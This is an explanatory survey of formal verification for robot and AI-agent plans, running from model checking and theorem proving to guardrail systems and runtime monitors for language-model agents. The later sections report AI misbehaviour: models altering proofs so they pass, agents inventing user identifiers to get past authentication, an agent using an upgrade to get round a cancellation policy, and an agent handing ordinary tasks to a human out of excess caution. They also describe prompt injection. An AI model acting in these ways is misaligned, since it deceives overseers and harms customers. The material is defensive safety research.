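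2. An ordinary model checker searches the network. If it finds that the goal state is unreachable, it writes a certificate, a record that lets another program confirm the result.
3. A second verified program checks the certificate.

A bug in the model checker can make the system fail, but it cannot produce a false verdict of "unsolvable", because the last program would reject the certificate. The translation tests invariants about quantities only at the start and end of each action, so the network allows some runs that match no valid plan. The system may therefore fail to certify some unsolvable tasks, but it will not certify a solvable task as unsolvable. Users still have to trust some unverified parts, including the parser and the program that fills in the objects for each action. If the model overstates energy use, a task that is unsolvable in the model may be feasible in practice.

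The proofs and code run to 43,000 lines. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Wang and Abdulaziz report that AI wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that add support for numerical quantities. Isabelle checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so people mainly need to read the definitions and the final theorem.

The method is limited by the size of the search. With 30 minutes and 48 GB of memory for each of 397 impossible problems, the system certified 75 and ran out of time or memory on most of the others. Five unverified alternatives each solved between 2 and 146. Of the 397 problems, 368 concern robots that carry pallets on a limited battery, and the system certified 68 of these. A planner called OPTIC identified 101 of the 368 as impossible before it began to search, by calculating that no robot had enough charge to move. The hospital should do simple calculations like this before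 it starts a search.

### How easily a valid plan can fail

A validator's approval applies to a single trace, the one in which every figure in the model is exactly right. Suppose each leg can use up to 20% more energy than the model predicts. In the worst case, the final charge is

60 − 1.2 × (8 + 14 + 12) = 60 − 40.8 = 19.2%.

This is below 20%, so the plan breaks the battery rule, with a robustness value of −0.8 points. The robot has 33.6% charge at the ward and falls below the limit only on the way back.

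One extra run was enough to find this. Using more energy on any leg can only lower the charge, so the run with 20% extra on every leg is the worst case. If the robot started at 61%, it would finish that run with 20.2% and pass, as would every milder case. Few plans have such an obvious worst case, because an action can be harmful if it comes too early or too late, and a delay in one place may cancel a delay in another.

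VAL's developers added a random test for such plans. *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans* (Fox, Howey and Long, 2005) describes how the program shifts the time of each action by a small random amount, validates the altered plan, and repeats this 1,000 times by default. VAL can also vary the actions' durations. It then reports how many of the altered plans were valid and where the others failed.

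One of their examples, from the 2002 competition, is a plan for a plane to carry passengers between cities. The plan was valid, but the planner had left gaps of only 0.001 time units between actions, the smallest the rules allowed. When the researchers let the times vary by the same amount, only 43.1% of the altered plans were valid. In 157 of the 1,000 runs, the plan first failed because the plane took off before a passenger had finished boarding.

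VAL can also search for the largest timing shift that a plan tolerates. For a plan that had to act near each peak and trough of a machine's temperature, VAL estimated this limit at 3.159 time units, and the exact value was √10, about 3.162. When shifts could be as large as 4 units, 122 of 1,000 altered plans passed.

Random shifts also make the tolerance setting unnecessary. With that setting, if action A came just before B and B just before C, VAL could treat A and B as simultaneous and never test B against C. But random testing doesn't guarantee that a bad order will be found. Fox and colleagues describe a plan with n simultaneous actions that works in every order except one. The strict rule against interference rejects this plan. With ten actions, each random run has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of using the bad order, so 1,000 runs would almost certainly all pass. Fox and colleagues think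 this risk may be acceptable.

VAL's treatment of quantities is narrower. When a condition compares a continuously changing quantity with a limit, VAL adds a small random error to the quantity for that comparison only. This suits a battery gauge that flickers around the true value, but it does not cover a robot that steadily uses 20% more charge than predicted, because the shortfall accumulates with each leg. VAL also does not vary quantities that change in discrete steps, such as the battery level in the hospital's table.

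To cover that case, the hospital has to vary the energy use of the actions, and the result depends on how it varies them. If it draws the extra use for each leg separately from a uniform distribution between 0 and 20%, only 1 run in 126 ends below the limit. But a worn battery or a heavy load would affect all three legs alike. If the hospital draws one figure from the same distribution and applies it to the whole trip, about 1 run in 8.5 ends below the limit.

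## Checking every way a plan can unfold

Model checking covers every order of actions that the model allows, so it cannot miss the one order in which a plan fails, as random runs can. It also works for policies, which a validator cannot step through.

### How the search works

Take the hospital robot's rerouting rule. From the pharmacy, the robot uses the lift if it works, otherwise the main hallway, and the isolation corridor only if both are closed. Checking this rule against the ban on the isolation corridor takes five steps:

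1. Define the states. Here a state records where the robot is (dock, pharmacy, lift, main hallway, isolation corridor or ward), whether it is loaded, whether the lift works and whether the hallway is open. That makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.
2. Define the transitions from each state to the next. In every transition the robot makes its next move, and either the lift or the hallway may change. One state can therefore have several successors.
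3. Write an automaton for the forbidden behaviour, a small diagram of states that follows the system as it runs. This rule needs only two, "OK" and "Error". The automaton switches to "Error" when the robot enters the isolation corridor, and stays there.
4. Pair each state of the system with each state of the automaton, which gives at most 96 pairs.
5. Starting from the initial pair, visit every pair that one transition can reach, then every pair that one more can reach, skipping those already visited. Stop on reaching "Error" or when no new pairs remain.

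For this rule, the search reaches "Error" in three transitions. The lift fails while the robot drives to the pharmacy, the hallway closes while the robot loads, and the robot then enters the isolation corridor. This run is the counterexample, and the search tries shorter runs first, so there can't be a shorter one.

Suppose the hospital changes the rule so that the robot waits at the pharmacy when both routes are closed. The search now runs out of new pairs without reaching "Error", which proves that the robot never enters the corridor in any run of the model. But the robot may now wait forever. No single moment can show that a rule such as "every delivery eventually arrives" has been broken, so the checker has to look for a loop that the system can repeat endlessly without delivering. Waiting at the pharmacy while both routes stay closed is such a loop.

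### State explosion and abstraction

The difficulty is the number of states. Each new component multiplies it:

| Component added | Possible values | Total combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's place | 6 | 6 |
| Loaded or not | 2 | 12 |
| Lift working or not | 2 | 24 |
| Hallway open or closed | 2 | 48 |
| Minute, from 0 to 19 | 20 | 960 |
| Battery, in whole per cent | 101 | 96,960 |
| Second robot, with its own place, load and battery | 1,212 | 117,515,520 |
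| Third robot | 1,212 | 142,428,810,240 |

A model checker visits only the combinations that can occur, but their number usually grows in the same way, a problem known as state explosion.

Engineers reduce it with abstraction, replacing part of the model with something coarser. For example, they could divide the battery into four bands: below 20%, 20–39%, 40–59%, and 60% or more. The model no longer contains the exact charge, so it has to allow for every outcome possible from any charge in a band. A robot that leaves the ward in the 20–39% band uses 12 points on the way back and may finish with anything from 8% to 27%. The search therefore reports a violation of the battery rule, but this is a false alarm because the robot in the hospital's plan leaves the ward with 38% and finishes with 26%.

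Replaying the counterexample in the detailed model shows that it is a false alarm and reveals where the bands are too wide. To get home with 20%, the robot needs at least 32% at the ward, and therefore 46% at the pharmacy and 54% at the dock. Five bands, divided at 20%, 32%, 46% and 54%, are enough to prove the rule for this plan, and they reduce the total for three robots from 142 billion to about 17 million.

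The coarse model allows every run of the detailed model and some extra runs, so a proof that something never happens in the coarse model also holds for the detailed one. The extra runs can cause false alarms, which take work to remove. If the abstraction leaves out possible events, such as hallway closures, a proof about the coarse model doesn't guarantee the same for the detailed one.

### Adding time

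A timed automaton measures time with clocks that run continuously. Counting in whole minutes adds many states and still misses what happens between one minute and the next. A transition can depend on a clock's value or reset the clock, and a state can limit how long the system may stay there. The clocks can take infinitely many values, but a model checker can group values that allow the same behaviour, so the search remains finite.

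UPPAAL is a widely used model checker for timed automata. In *Synthesis and Verification of Mission Plans for Multiple Autonomous Agents*, Gu, Baranov and colleagues (2024) used it to plan the work of autonomous trucks in a quarry, a case provided by Volvo Construction Equipment. They used it to check whether the model could reach a state in which no stones were left to move. If the model can reach that state, UPPAAL returns a trace that leads there, which serves as the schedule. UPPAAL can also search for the fastest such trace.

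In one version of the case, three trucks that each carry 15 tons must move 90 tons. A wheel loader fills a truck in 10 seconds and the primary crusher takes 60, but a truck may use the wheel loader only when two others are already at the crusher. Trucks must charge for 30 seconds whenever they pass a charging station. UPPAAL's query language could not express that charging must be the next action after arrival, so the researchers added an automaton for each truck. It moves from "Sleep" to "Wait" when the truck arrives at a station, and back to "Sleep" if the truck charges. If the truck does anything else, the automaton moves to "Error". UPPAAL verified that no truck's automaton can reach "Error".

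The fastest schedule took 6.9 minutes, but this figure does not describe a real quarry. The case did not specify any distances, so Gu and colleagues chose ones that would let the trucks finish without running out of charge.

Planning the whole mission in the model checker UPPAAL was infeasible, so a separate program kept the model small by finding routes on a map and passing only the travel times to UPPAAL. If the resulting schedule sent a truck through an area while it was temporarily closed, the routing program found another route and UPPAAL planned again.

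With one truck and up to ten places to visit, UPPAAL almost always needed less than 0.3 seconds. It exceeded the one-hour limit with three trucks and five places, and four trucks and only three places. Gu and colleagues attribute this to state explosion, but consider the performance adequate for missions that an operator plans about once a day.

Reusing an existing plan can make planning faster. In one case, four tasks were added to a two-truck mission that already had three. Planning from scratch took 623 seconds, while keeping the decisions in the existing plan and fitting the new tasks around them took 44.5 seconds.

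The abstraction also left out collisions between vehicles and with moving obstacles, so two trucks can meet head-on in a narrow lane without violating anything in this model. Gu (2020), in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier proposed handling collisions in a separate layer that models continuous movement. The guarantee about the schedule therefore has to be combined with a separate guarantee about how the vehicles drive.

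### Plans that work whatever the platform does

Gu and colleagues point out that their kind of planning assumes the agents fully control their surroundings, which is often untrue. Suppose the robot may have to wait up to three minutes for the hospital's lift. A planner that can choose the waiting time will set it to zero and have the robot deliver at minute 13. If the planner can't control the wait, the robot may arrive at minute 16, a minute late.

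Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Aware Mission Planning*, define the problem so that the planner chooses only the plan. The platform, meaning the machine that carries out the plan together with its surroundings, may do anything its own model allows. A solution is a plan π such that:

- π reaches the goal in the planning model, and
- in *every* run of the platform that follows π, each command is possible when it is due, and the platform never enters a bad state.

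Logicians write this pattern as ∃∀, "there exists a plan such that for all executions".

One example is an industrial process that needs two rounds of work, each lasting 20 time units. After the first round, a component is hot and must cool for 10 units before the second, unless the plan includes a cooldown action, which takes only 2. If the process runs past 50 units, the platform may enter a bad state. These details appear only in the platform's model.

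| Plan | What can happen on the platform |
|---|---|
| Work from 1 to 21 and from 32 to 52, finish at 55 | The process passes 50 units, so the platform can enter the bad state |
| Work from 1 to 21 and from 22 to 42, finish at 45 | The component is still hot at 22, so the second round cannot start |
| Work, cooldown, work | Every run is safe |

All three plans reach the goal in the planning model. The cooldown has no effect in that model, so nothing would lead an ordinary planner to include it.

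Panjkovic and colleagues tried two ways of finding such plans. The first is to write the whole problem as a single logical formula and give it to a solver. In the second, a planner proposes an order of actions without fixing their exact times, and a checker looks for times that keep every run of the platform safe. If there are none, the checker finds the shortest opening part of the plan that no choice of times can make safe, and the planner avoids every plan that begins that way. If the checker rejected only one timed plan, the planner could shift an action slightly and fail again for the same reason.

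Both methods were tested on versions of this factory and on a rover that must send messages without letting its radio go into standby between them. Each attempt was limited to four hours and 20 GB of memory. The loop of planner and checker solved 130 problems, and the single formula solved 87. The loop needed between one and eight rounds.

Both methods check platform runs only up to a certain length, which the user sets as a multiple of the number of steps in the plan. An action counts as two steps, its start and its end. Adding up the results by this multiple shows how quickly a stronger guarantee becomes expensive:

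| Platform steps checked per plan step | Solved with a single formula | Solved with planner and checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 63 |
| 3 | 22 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 21 |
| 5 | 8 | 13 |

If the platform can take more steps than the limit allows, the check may miss an unsafe run. Panjkovic and colleagues argue that engineers can usually work out a high enough limit, because a plan lasts a finite time and most platforms can make only a limited number of transitions in that time. They suggest methods that don't need a limit as future work.

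### When failure is possible but unlikely

Requiring every execution to be safe can rule out every useful plan. Suppose each of the three legs of the hospital robot's route is blocked with probability 0.02, independently of the others, and a detour uses 10 percentage points of battery. The robot normally finishes with 26%, so one detour would leave it with 16% and break the battery rule. A check that allows no exceptions would reject the plan, whereas probabilistic model checking calculates how likely the failure is.

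The model now attaches a probability to each transition, and the checker can work backwards from the end. After any detour, failure is certain. Before one, the chances are:

- At the ward with 38%: 0.02.
- At the pharmacy with 52%: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0396.
- At the dock with 60%: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0396 ≈ 0.0588.

The result is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. This calculation is easy to do by hand for three legs, but programs such as PRISM can do it for models with far more states. Researchers have also used PRISM to check a robot that hands objects to people.

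Probabilistic model checkers can also handle choices. Suppose the robot may wait for a blockage to clear instead of taking the detour, that waiting uses no charge, and that any wait takes more than two minutes. On the first two legs, waiting makes the delivery late and a detour breaks the battery rule, so a blockage means breaking a rule either way. The trip home has no deadline, so the robot can safely wait. The best policy therefore has a 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0% chance of breaking a rule, compared with 5.9% for a policy that always takes the detour. A probabilistic model checker can find both the best and the worst policy.

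These percentages are exact for the model, but the blockage rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 0.05, the original plan fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The hospital could reduce its dependence on the estimate by starting the robot at 64%. One detour would then leave exactly 20%, which the rule allows, so the plan would fail only if there were at least two blockages. The risk would fall to about 0.12% at a blockage rate of 0.02, and 0.73% at 0.05.

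This improvement depends on the blockages being independent. If the blockages come from a fire drill that has a 0.02 probability of happening and blocks all three legs at once, the plan fails 2% of the time with either starting charge.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A braking robot's speed, unlike a clock's, changes continuously, and so does its distance from a person walking towards it. Engineers can describe such motion with differential equations and prove a result for all speeds and positions at once. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, using KeYmaera, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion.

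The proof uses differential dynamic logic, in which the formula φ → [α]ψ means that if φ holds at the start, ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. Here, α repeats the following round any number of times. An obstacle takes any direction and any speed up to V. The robot brakes, stays stopped if already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve if a safety test allows it. Both then move for at most ε seconds, the robot's maximum reaction time.

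The safety test compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance needed to stop. If the robot's speed is v, its greatest acceleration A and its braking power b, the test requires

distance > v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)).

The term v²/2b is the robot's braking distance. The rest accounts for how far the robot may travel before it reacts, the extra speed it may gain in that time, and how far the obstacle can approach before the robot stops.

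According to the theorem, a robot that starts at rest and follows this program never touches an obstacle while it is moving. Mitsch and colleagues call this *passive safety*. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every round preserves. The invariant is that a moving robot is more than v²/2b + V·v/b from any obstacle, which leaves enough room to brake. V, A, b and ε are symbols in the proof, so it holds for any robot whose values fit the model.

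Take a robot travelling at 1 m/s that can accelerate and brake at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds, and people who walk at up to 1 m/s. The formula gives

0.5 + 1 + 2 × (0.00125 + 0.1) ≈ 1.70 m.

For obstacles that never move, the distance is about 0.60 m. The paper's table for moving obstacles lists 0.61 m for these values, a figure apparently copied from the table for stationary ones. KeYmaera checked the formula but not the table, so an engineer should calculate the distance from the formula. By a similar calculation, if the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, this robot may travel at up to 1.48 m/s if obstacles stay still, but only 0.77 m/s if they can move at 1 m/s.

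The theorem assumes that no obstacle moves faster than V, that the brakes deliver at least b, and that the controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The basic version also assumes that the robot measures its own position and speed exactly. Further theorems allow for bounded errors. An error of up to 10 cm in the robot's position adds 10 cm to the required distance. Brakes that may deliver only half their normal force add much more, raising the distance in the example from 1.70 m to about 3.30 m.

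Passive safety also allows some collisions. A person can walk into the robot after it has stopped, and the robot may stop too close for a fast-moving person to avoid it. A stronger version, *passive friendly safety*, also leaves room for the obstacle to react and brake. If a person needs half a second to react and can slow down at 1 m/s², this adds another metre. Avoiding a collision still depends on the person trying to stop.

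The robot must also be able to see in every direction. Mitsch and colleagues prove a weaker result for a robot that sees only ahead. It must be able to stop within the area it can see, and anything approaching from outside that area is responsible for avoiding the robot.

None of these safety theorems guarantees that the robot will make a delivery, since a robot that never moves satisfies them all. The researchers therefore proved separately that the robot can reach a point on a straight path and cross an intersection. For the intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving, because a vehicle that parks in the middle could block the robot forever.

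### Neural network controllers

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations, so a program can calculate bounds on its output for a range of inputs. Suppose one unit computes max(0, 2x − y), with x between 1.0 and 1.2 and y between 0.5 and 0.7. Its output then lies between 1.3 and 1.9. Repeating this calculation through every layer can prove, for example, that a controller always brakes when its distance sensor reads less than a metre.

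The bounds become loose when the same quantity appears more than once. In this example, a simple method puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. More careful methods track how quantities are related but take longer. Checking a controller over a whole drive is harder, because each action changes the next input and the errors in the bounds can build up. Requirements that involve camera images are also hard to specify, because nobody can write a formula that picks out every image showing a person.

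Another approach is to prove that every choice the network is allowed to make is safe. The theorem of Mitsch and colleagues covers any way of choosing a curve, as long as the choice passes the safety test. They point out that path planners unrelated to their algorithm can also use the result if a monitor checks each decision against the test. A neural network could be one of these planners. The robot would brake if the network proposed a curve that failed the test, so nobody would need to prove anything about the network itself. The guarantee would still depend on correct measurements of the obstacles, which may come from another neural network.

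Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, can also do part of the planning. For the quarry, Gu and colleagues combined it with model checking. The combined method works better than exhaustive search when there are many trucks, but exhaustive search is better when there are few trucks and the goal requires a long sequence of actions.

### Building a plan that is correct from the start

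UPPAAL's quarry schedule needed no separate approval because the search that found it had already applied the rules. Such a plan is correct by construction. When a validator rejects a finished plan, someone has to find another, which may also fail. A planner given all the constraints can avoid these failures as it searches, but it has to handle the whole state explosion, whereas a validator follows a single trace. Panjkovic and colleagues compromise with a loop in which a fast planner ignores the platform and each failed check rules out a whole family of plans.

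The guarantee is also only as reliable as the program that builds the plan, since a bug in UPPAAL could produce a faulty schedule. Validation takes little computation, so running an independent validator on the finished plan makes sense anyway.

Engineers can go further and prove that a program that produces plans is correct. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* describes how OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6-Sol wrote such programs and proved in Lean that they work for every valid problem in a domain. In one domain, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he must tighten loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. In the program's plans, he picks up every spanner he passes and uses a new one for each nut. The theorem covers any number of nuts and any length of path, so nobody has to validate the individual plans.

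The model wrote programs for 13 domains, and each program solved six small test problems. It then proved 12 of them correct. For seven, it wrote the whole proof in one piece within a few attempts. For the other six, it returned a statement that a complete proof was too complex, so the researchers had it sketch the proof and fill in the parts one by one. This worked for all except Transport, whose program still solved every problem in two larger test sets. Writing a program and its proof took between 9 and 54 minutes.

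Language models sometimes make a proof pass by changing what it proves. The researchers therefore rejected any code that altered Lean's notation, checked that the theorem was worded exactly as they had specified, and allowed only Lean's standard axioms. They also rebuilt each proof from scratch and ran a separate checker on it. With these precautions, users do not have to trust the language model.

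People still supplied corrected strategies from an earlier project and facts that stay true throughout a plan, such as that every nut is either loose or tight. They also defined which problems count as valid. In the spanner domain, a valid problem has at least as many spanners as nuts and a path without loops. The theorem applies only to valid problems.

The hospital could not yet use the method for all its rules. The method covers only true-or-false facts, so it cannot handle the battery limit or the 15-minute deadline. The theorem also guarantees only that every action is possible and that the plan reaches its goal. To keep the robot out of the isolation corridor, the hospital would have to make that ban one of the conditions for driving.

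## Checking plans written by language models

If the hospital asked a language model for a delivery plan, the model might write a paragraph telling the robot to fetch the medicine from the pharmacy, take it to the ward and return. A validator cannot step through prose, so a program must first translate the paragraph into a formal plan. As with constraints, the translation may be wrong.

A language model may produce a different plan when given the same request again. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, asked GPT-4o-mini for a program that turns a robot right at an intersection, and varied only the random seed. One program made the robot stop for a pedestrian but then drive on without checking again, so it could move towards a second pedestrian. A model checker found this error and passed the other program.

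A language model that writes a plan often carries it out too, calling software tools one at a time and reading each result before making the next call. It may skip or add steps, and a proof about the plan applies only while the model follows the plan.

### A cancellation plan that fails its check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents of this kind, such as an airline's customer-service agent. A language model reads the company's written rules and the descriptions of its tools, and drafts two kinds of specification. A *tool contract* consists of a precondition on a tool's inputs and a postcondition, which states what will be true of its result. A *policy specification* restricts the sequence of calls. "Policy" here means the company's rules, not a rule for choosing the next action. People then check the formulas against the written rules clause by clause,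 correcting them and adding missing ones. This review took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

One airline rule is that the agent must confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. As a formula over the trace of calls, it reads roughly:

for every Cancel call c there is a NoFlown call c′ such that c′ comes before c, both concern the same reservation, and c′ returned "true".

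The planner, also a language model, writes its plan as a *guarded transition system*. This is a diagram of states in which each transition performs at most one action and has a guard, a condition under which the agent may take it. The paper's example is a plan for cancelling a reservation:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Work out how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

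Soteria translates the plan for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove three properties. For each state s, the translation includes a formula, Σ(s), for everything known about the plan's variables at that point. After step 2, for example, Σ(s) contains the postconditions of the two tools the agent has called.

- **Tool contracts:** every call satisfies its precondition. If a transition has guard g and its tool has precondition P, Dafny must prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P.
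- **Progress:** the plan never gets stuck. Some values must satisfy Σ(s), or the agent could never reach the state, and at least one guard must always be true: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. In step 3 the guards are "24 or less" and "more than 24", which cover every case.
- **Policy compliance:** every path through the plan satisfies the policy specifications. The translation keeps a log of the calls on each path and tests the formulas on the log where the path ends.

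The cancellation plan fails the last check. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a Cancel call but no NoFlown call, so the c′ that the formula requires does not exist. Dafny reports the failure, and the planner gets a diagnosis and a limited number of attempts to repair the plan, eight in the main experiments. No tool has run by then, so no booking has been cancelled.

The proof covers every result the tools could return, if the contracts describe the tools correctly. Plans cannot contain loops, and long plans are hard to get right, so the planner can use ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds. Soteria verifies each sub-plan separately and then treats it as a single call with its own contract. With GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 planning rounds produced a verified plan when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

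If the attempts run out, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan. The language model that executes the plan, called the executor, receives it as a flowchart of the remaining steps but can call any tool. A runtime monitor therefore checks each proposed call against the same specifications and blocks any call that would violate one. The executor then receives the reason for the block with the remaining steps. Soteria also has a strict mode, in which the executor can make only the calls that a fully verified plan allows. This mode also blocks harmless calls, such as looking up a second reservation the customer asked about.

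### What the proof added and what the monitor added

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for an online shop, and 43 that involved files, documents and a computer terminal. They used four language models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, a language-model judge and two runtime monitors. With Soteria, 100% of the tasks were free of violations, while no baseline exceeded 93% on any benchmark. In every comparison, agents with Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation than the best baseline did. The margin ranged from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, and on average they completed 1.7 times as many. The largest gain was for Opus 4.6 in the online shop, from 46.5% with the best baseline to 90.4% with Soteria.

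The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so the 100% result shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the company's rules. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

One of their examples suggests that the formulas may still leave a gap. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which the airline lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues consider this a workaround that the airline's policy does not permit. The agent broke the formulas because it had skipped the required checks. But if it had looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and confirmed that the customer had not flown, it would have satisfied both cancellation formulas.

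The researchers added the components one at a time on the airline tasks to find out what each contributed. The first row below comes from their main comparison.

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini, success | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, success | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| + proof before execution | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
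| + sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| + runtime monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The proof alone made little difference, since two percentage points is only one of the 50 tasks. The monitor removed all the remaining violations and raised the success rate by 10 percentage points for one language model and 24 for the other. Since nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed the proof once it had sub-plans, most of its remaining violations probably occurred when the executor departed from a correct plan.

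However, the researchers never ran their monitor without a verified plan, so the table does not show how much the monitor's success depends on having that plan to return to after a block. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, a baseline monitor that enforced a translation of the same rules without a plan. It reached 50% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36% with Gemini, compared with Soteria's 60% and 62%. This suggests that the plan helps, but the two monitors also differ in the rules they can express.

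A plan can also help an agent that is too cautious. In the online shop, the unguarded Opus 4.6 made the expected change to the customer's order or account in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. With Soteria's plan, it made the change every time.

Soteria's gains varied between tests. On the 43 file and document tasks, it raised the number that Opus 4.6 completed without a violation from five to eight, but lowered the total completed from 13 to eight. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three repair attempts instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan after each customer message. For Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 instead of $0.32.

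### Executing the plan that passed the check

An ordinary program that executes a plan cannot depart from it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read. In CaMeL, one language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. A second language model extracts facts from untrusted text such as emails but has no access to tools.

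CaMeLoT checks the program before the interpreter runs it. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, records where each value comes from, and passes the result to the model checker nuXmv. In one example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the second language model find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. nuXmv rejects the program because it breaks the rule that recipients must come from a trusted source, as an attacker could have planted a false address in the channel. The first language model then receives the counterexample and tries to repair the program.

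The check covers the order of the calls and the origin of their inputs on every path through the program. It ignores the conditions that decide between branches and treats every branch as possible, so it can reject safe plans. For the same reason, CaMeLoT could not check the airline's 24-hour rule, which depends on a number.

The same simplification weakens the rules that CaMeLoT derives from the user's request. For example, one user wants the agent to change a password if recent transactions look suspicious. The derived rule requires that changing the password remain possible after the agent has read the transactions, so a program that changes the password every time would satisfy it.

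Nikolaou and colleagues found that the check fully covered 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL enforces on tools with side effects. CaMeL still enforces the rest during execution, when it has the information they depend on. Of 97 test tasks, 22 failed under both systems because the program was permitted but did not do what the user wanted.

### When a language model writes the specification too

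Both systems rely on people to supply the safety rules. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) automates this step too, for farmers who want to give a robot its mission in plain English. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the mission, and another separately writes a temporal-logic formula for the same request. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match what the farmer asked for. If they do, the model checker SPIN tests whether the mission satisfies the formula.

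SPIN guarantees only that the mission agrees with the formula. If the two copies of Claude misread a request in the same way, only GPT-5's judgement could catch the mistake before deployment. In tests, the system still succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, five at each of 14 missions. The checks found 16 conflicts between mission, formula and request, and the system resolved 10 of them by itself.

The checks missed one obvious danger. A farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet, so a robot planting along either side would have left the field. The language models had the field's dimensions, yet the paper's results list the mission as a success in all five attempts. The formulas cannot contain "always", because the system needs formulas that a finite run can satisfy. They could still have required the robot to stay inside the field until the mission ended, but the farmer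 hadn't asked for that. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that some constraints should apply to every mission, whatever the user asks for.

### Using the checker's verdicts for training

A model checker can also select plans to train a language model on. Yang and colleagues trained a language model on 100 driving programs that had passed the check. On new driving tasks, the trained version wrote compliant programs nearly every time, an improvement of more than 50% on the original. On tasks for other robots, the average improvement was about 30%. Putting one worked example in the prompt improved results on the driving tasks as much as training did. Programs produced with either method can still be wrong, so someone has to check each one.

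The paper reduces this checking with a theorem that individually safe programs remain safe when a robot runs them one after another, as long as the step from one to the next breaks no rule. The theorem works for the paper's own rules, such as not driving in the step after seeing a pedestrian, because any violation involves only two neighbouring steps. It fails for rules that depend on what happened more than one step earlier.

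Suppose the hospital forbids its robot to carry medicine after carrying waste. One program carries waste and another carries medicine, and each obeys the rule on its own. If the robot runs them in that order with a pause in between, the whole sequence breaks the rule, although the step between the programs does not. In Soteria, the proof for a larger plan also leaves out the steps inside its sub-plans, but the runtime monitor tracks the whole sequence of calls.

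*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdicts to train a classifier that needs no formula for a new rule. A language model reads a plan and a rule in English, decides whether the plan complies, and explains why. The classifier uses the plan and the explanation to predict whether a model checker would agree with this decision. If it predicts disagreement, RepV reverses the decision. RepV calls a plan "safe" when the language model and the model checker agree, even if they agree that the plan breaks the rule.

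After training on 400 plans, RepV gave the same answer as the model checker at least 95% of the time on driving tasks, and 90% of the time for an indoor robot and a drone. As the last check before a robot moves, it would get between one plan in 20 and one in 10 wrong. RepV also outputs the probability that its answer is correct, which the paper calls a "probabilistic guarantee". This probability is estimated from a second set of 400 driving plans and is reliable only if new plans resemble those, so it may not be reliable for a drone.

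RepV saves the work of writing a formula for each new rule, but it takes about 2.5 seconds per plan, whereas the model checker takes less than 0.1 seconds.

### The verifier tax

Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) measured this on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used. The study compared a plain tool-calling agent, an agent with a planning stage, and a planning agent whose actions were also checked against the rules. It ran each agent separately on two small open-weight language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

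The checks blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, depending on the setting, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Agents rarely recovered from a block. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time in simpler tasks, and the rate was close to zero in complex retail tasks. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computing power. The study's term for this overhead is the "verifier tax".

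Many tasks ended in what Dantas and colleagues call unsafe success, mainly because agents made up user identifiers to get past the authentication step. The paper also describes the monitor blocking made-up identifiers, which left the agent trying one after another. But if made-up identifiers led to completed tasks, the monitor must have missed some of them.

With Soteria, agents safely completed 60% to 88% of airline tasks and 35% to 90% of retail tasks. Part of the difference must come from the language models. AgentSpec also blocks actions without supplying a verified plan, but the larger language models that He and colleagues used still safely completed 26% to 56% of airline tasks with it. In retail, though, all four language models had success rates 1 to 9 percentage points lower with AgentSpec than with no guardrail, which looks like a much milder form of the same problem.

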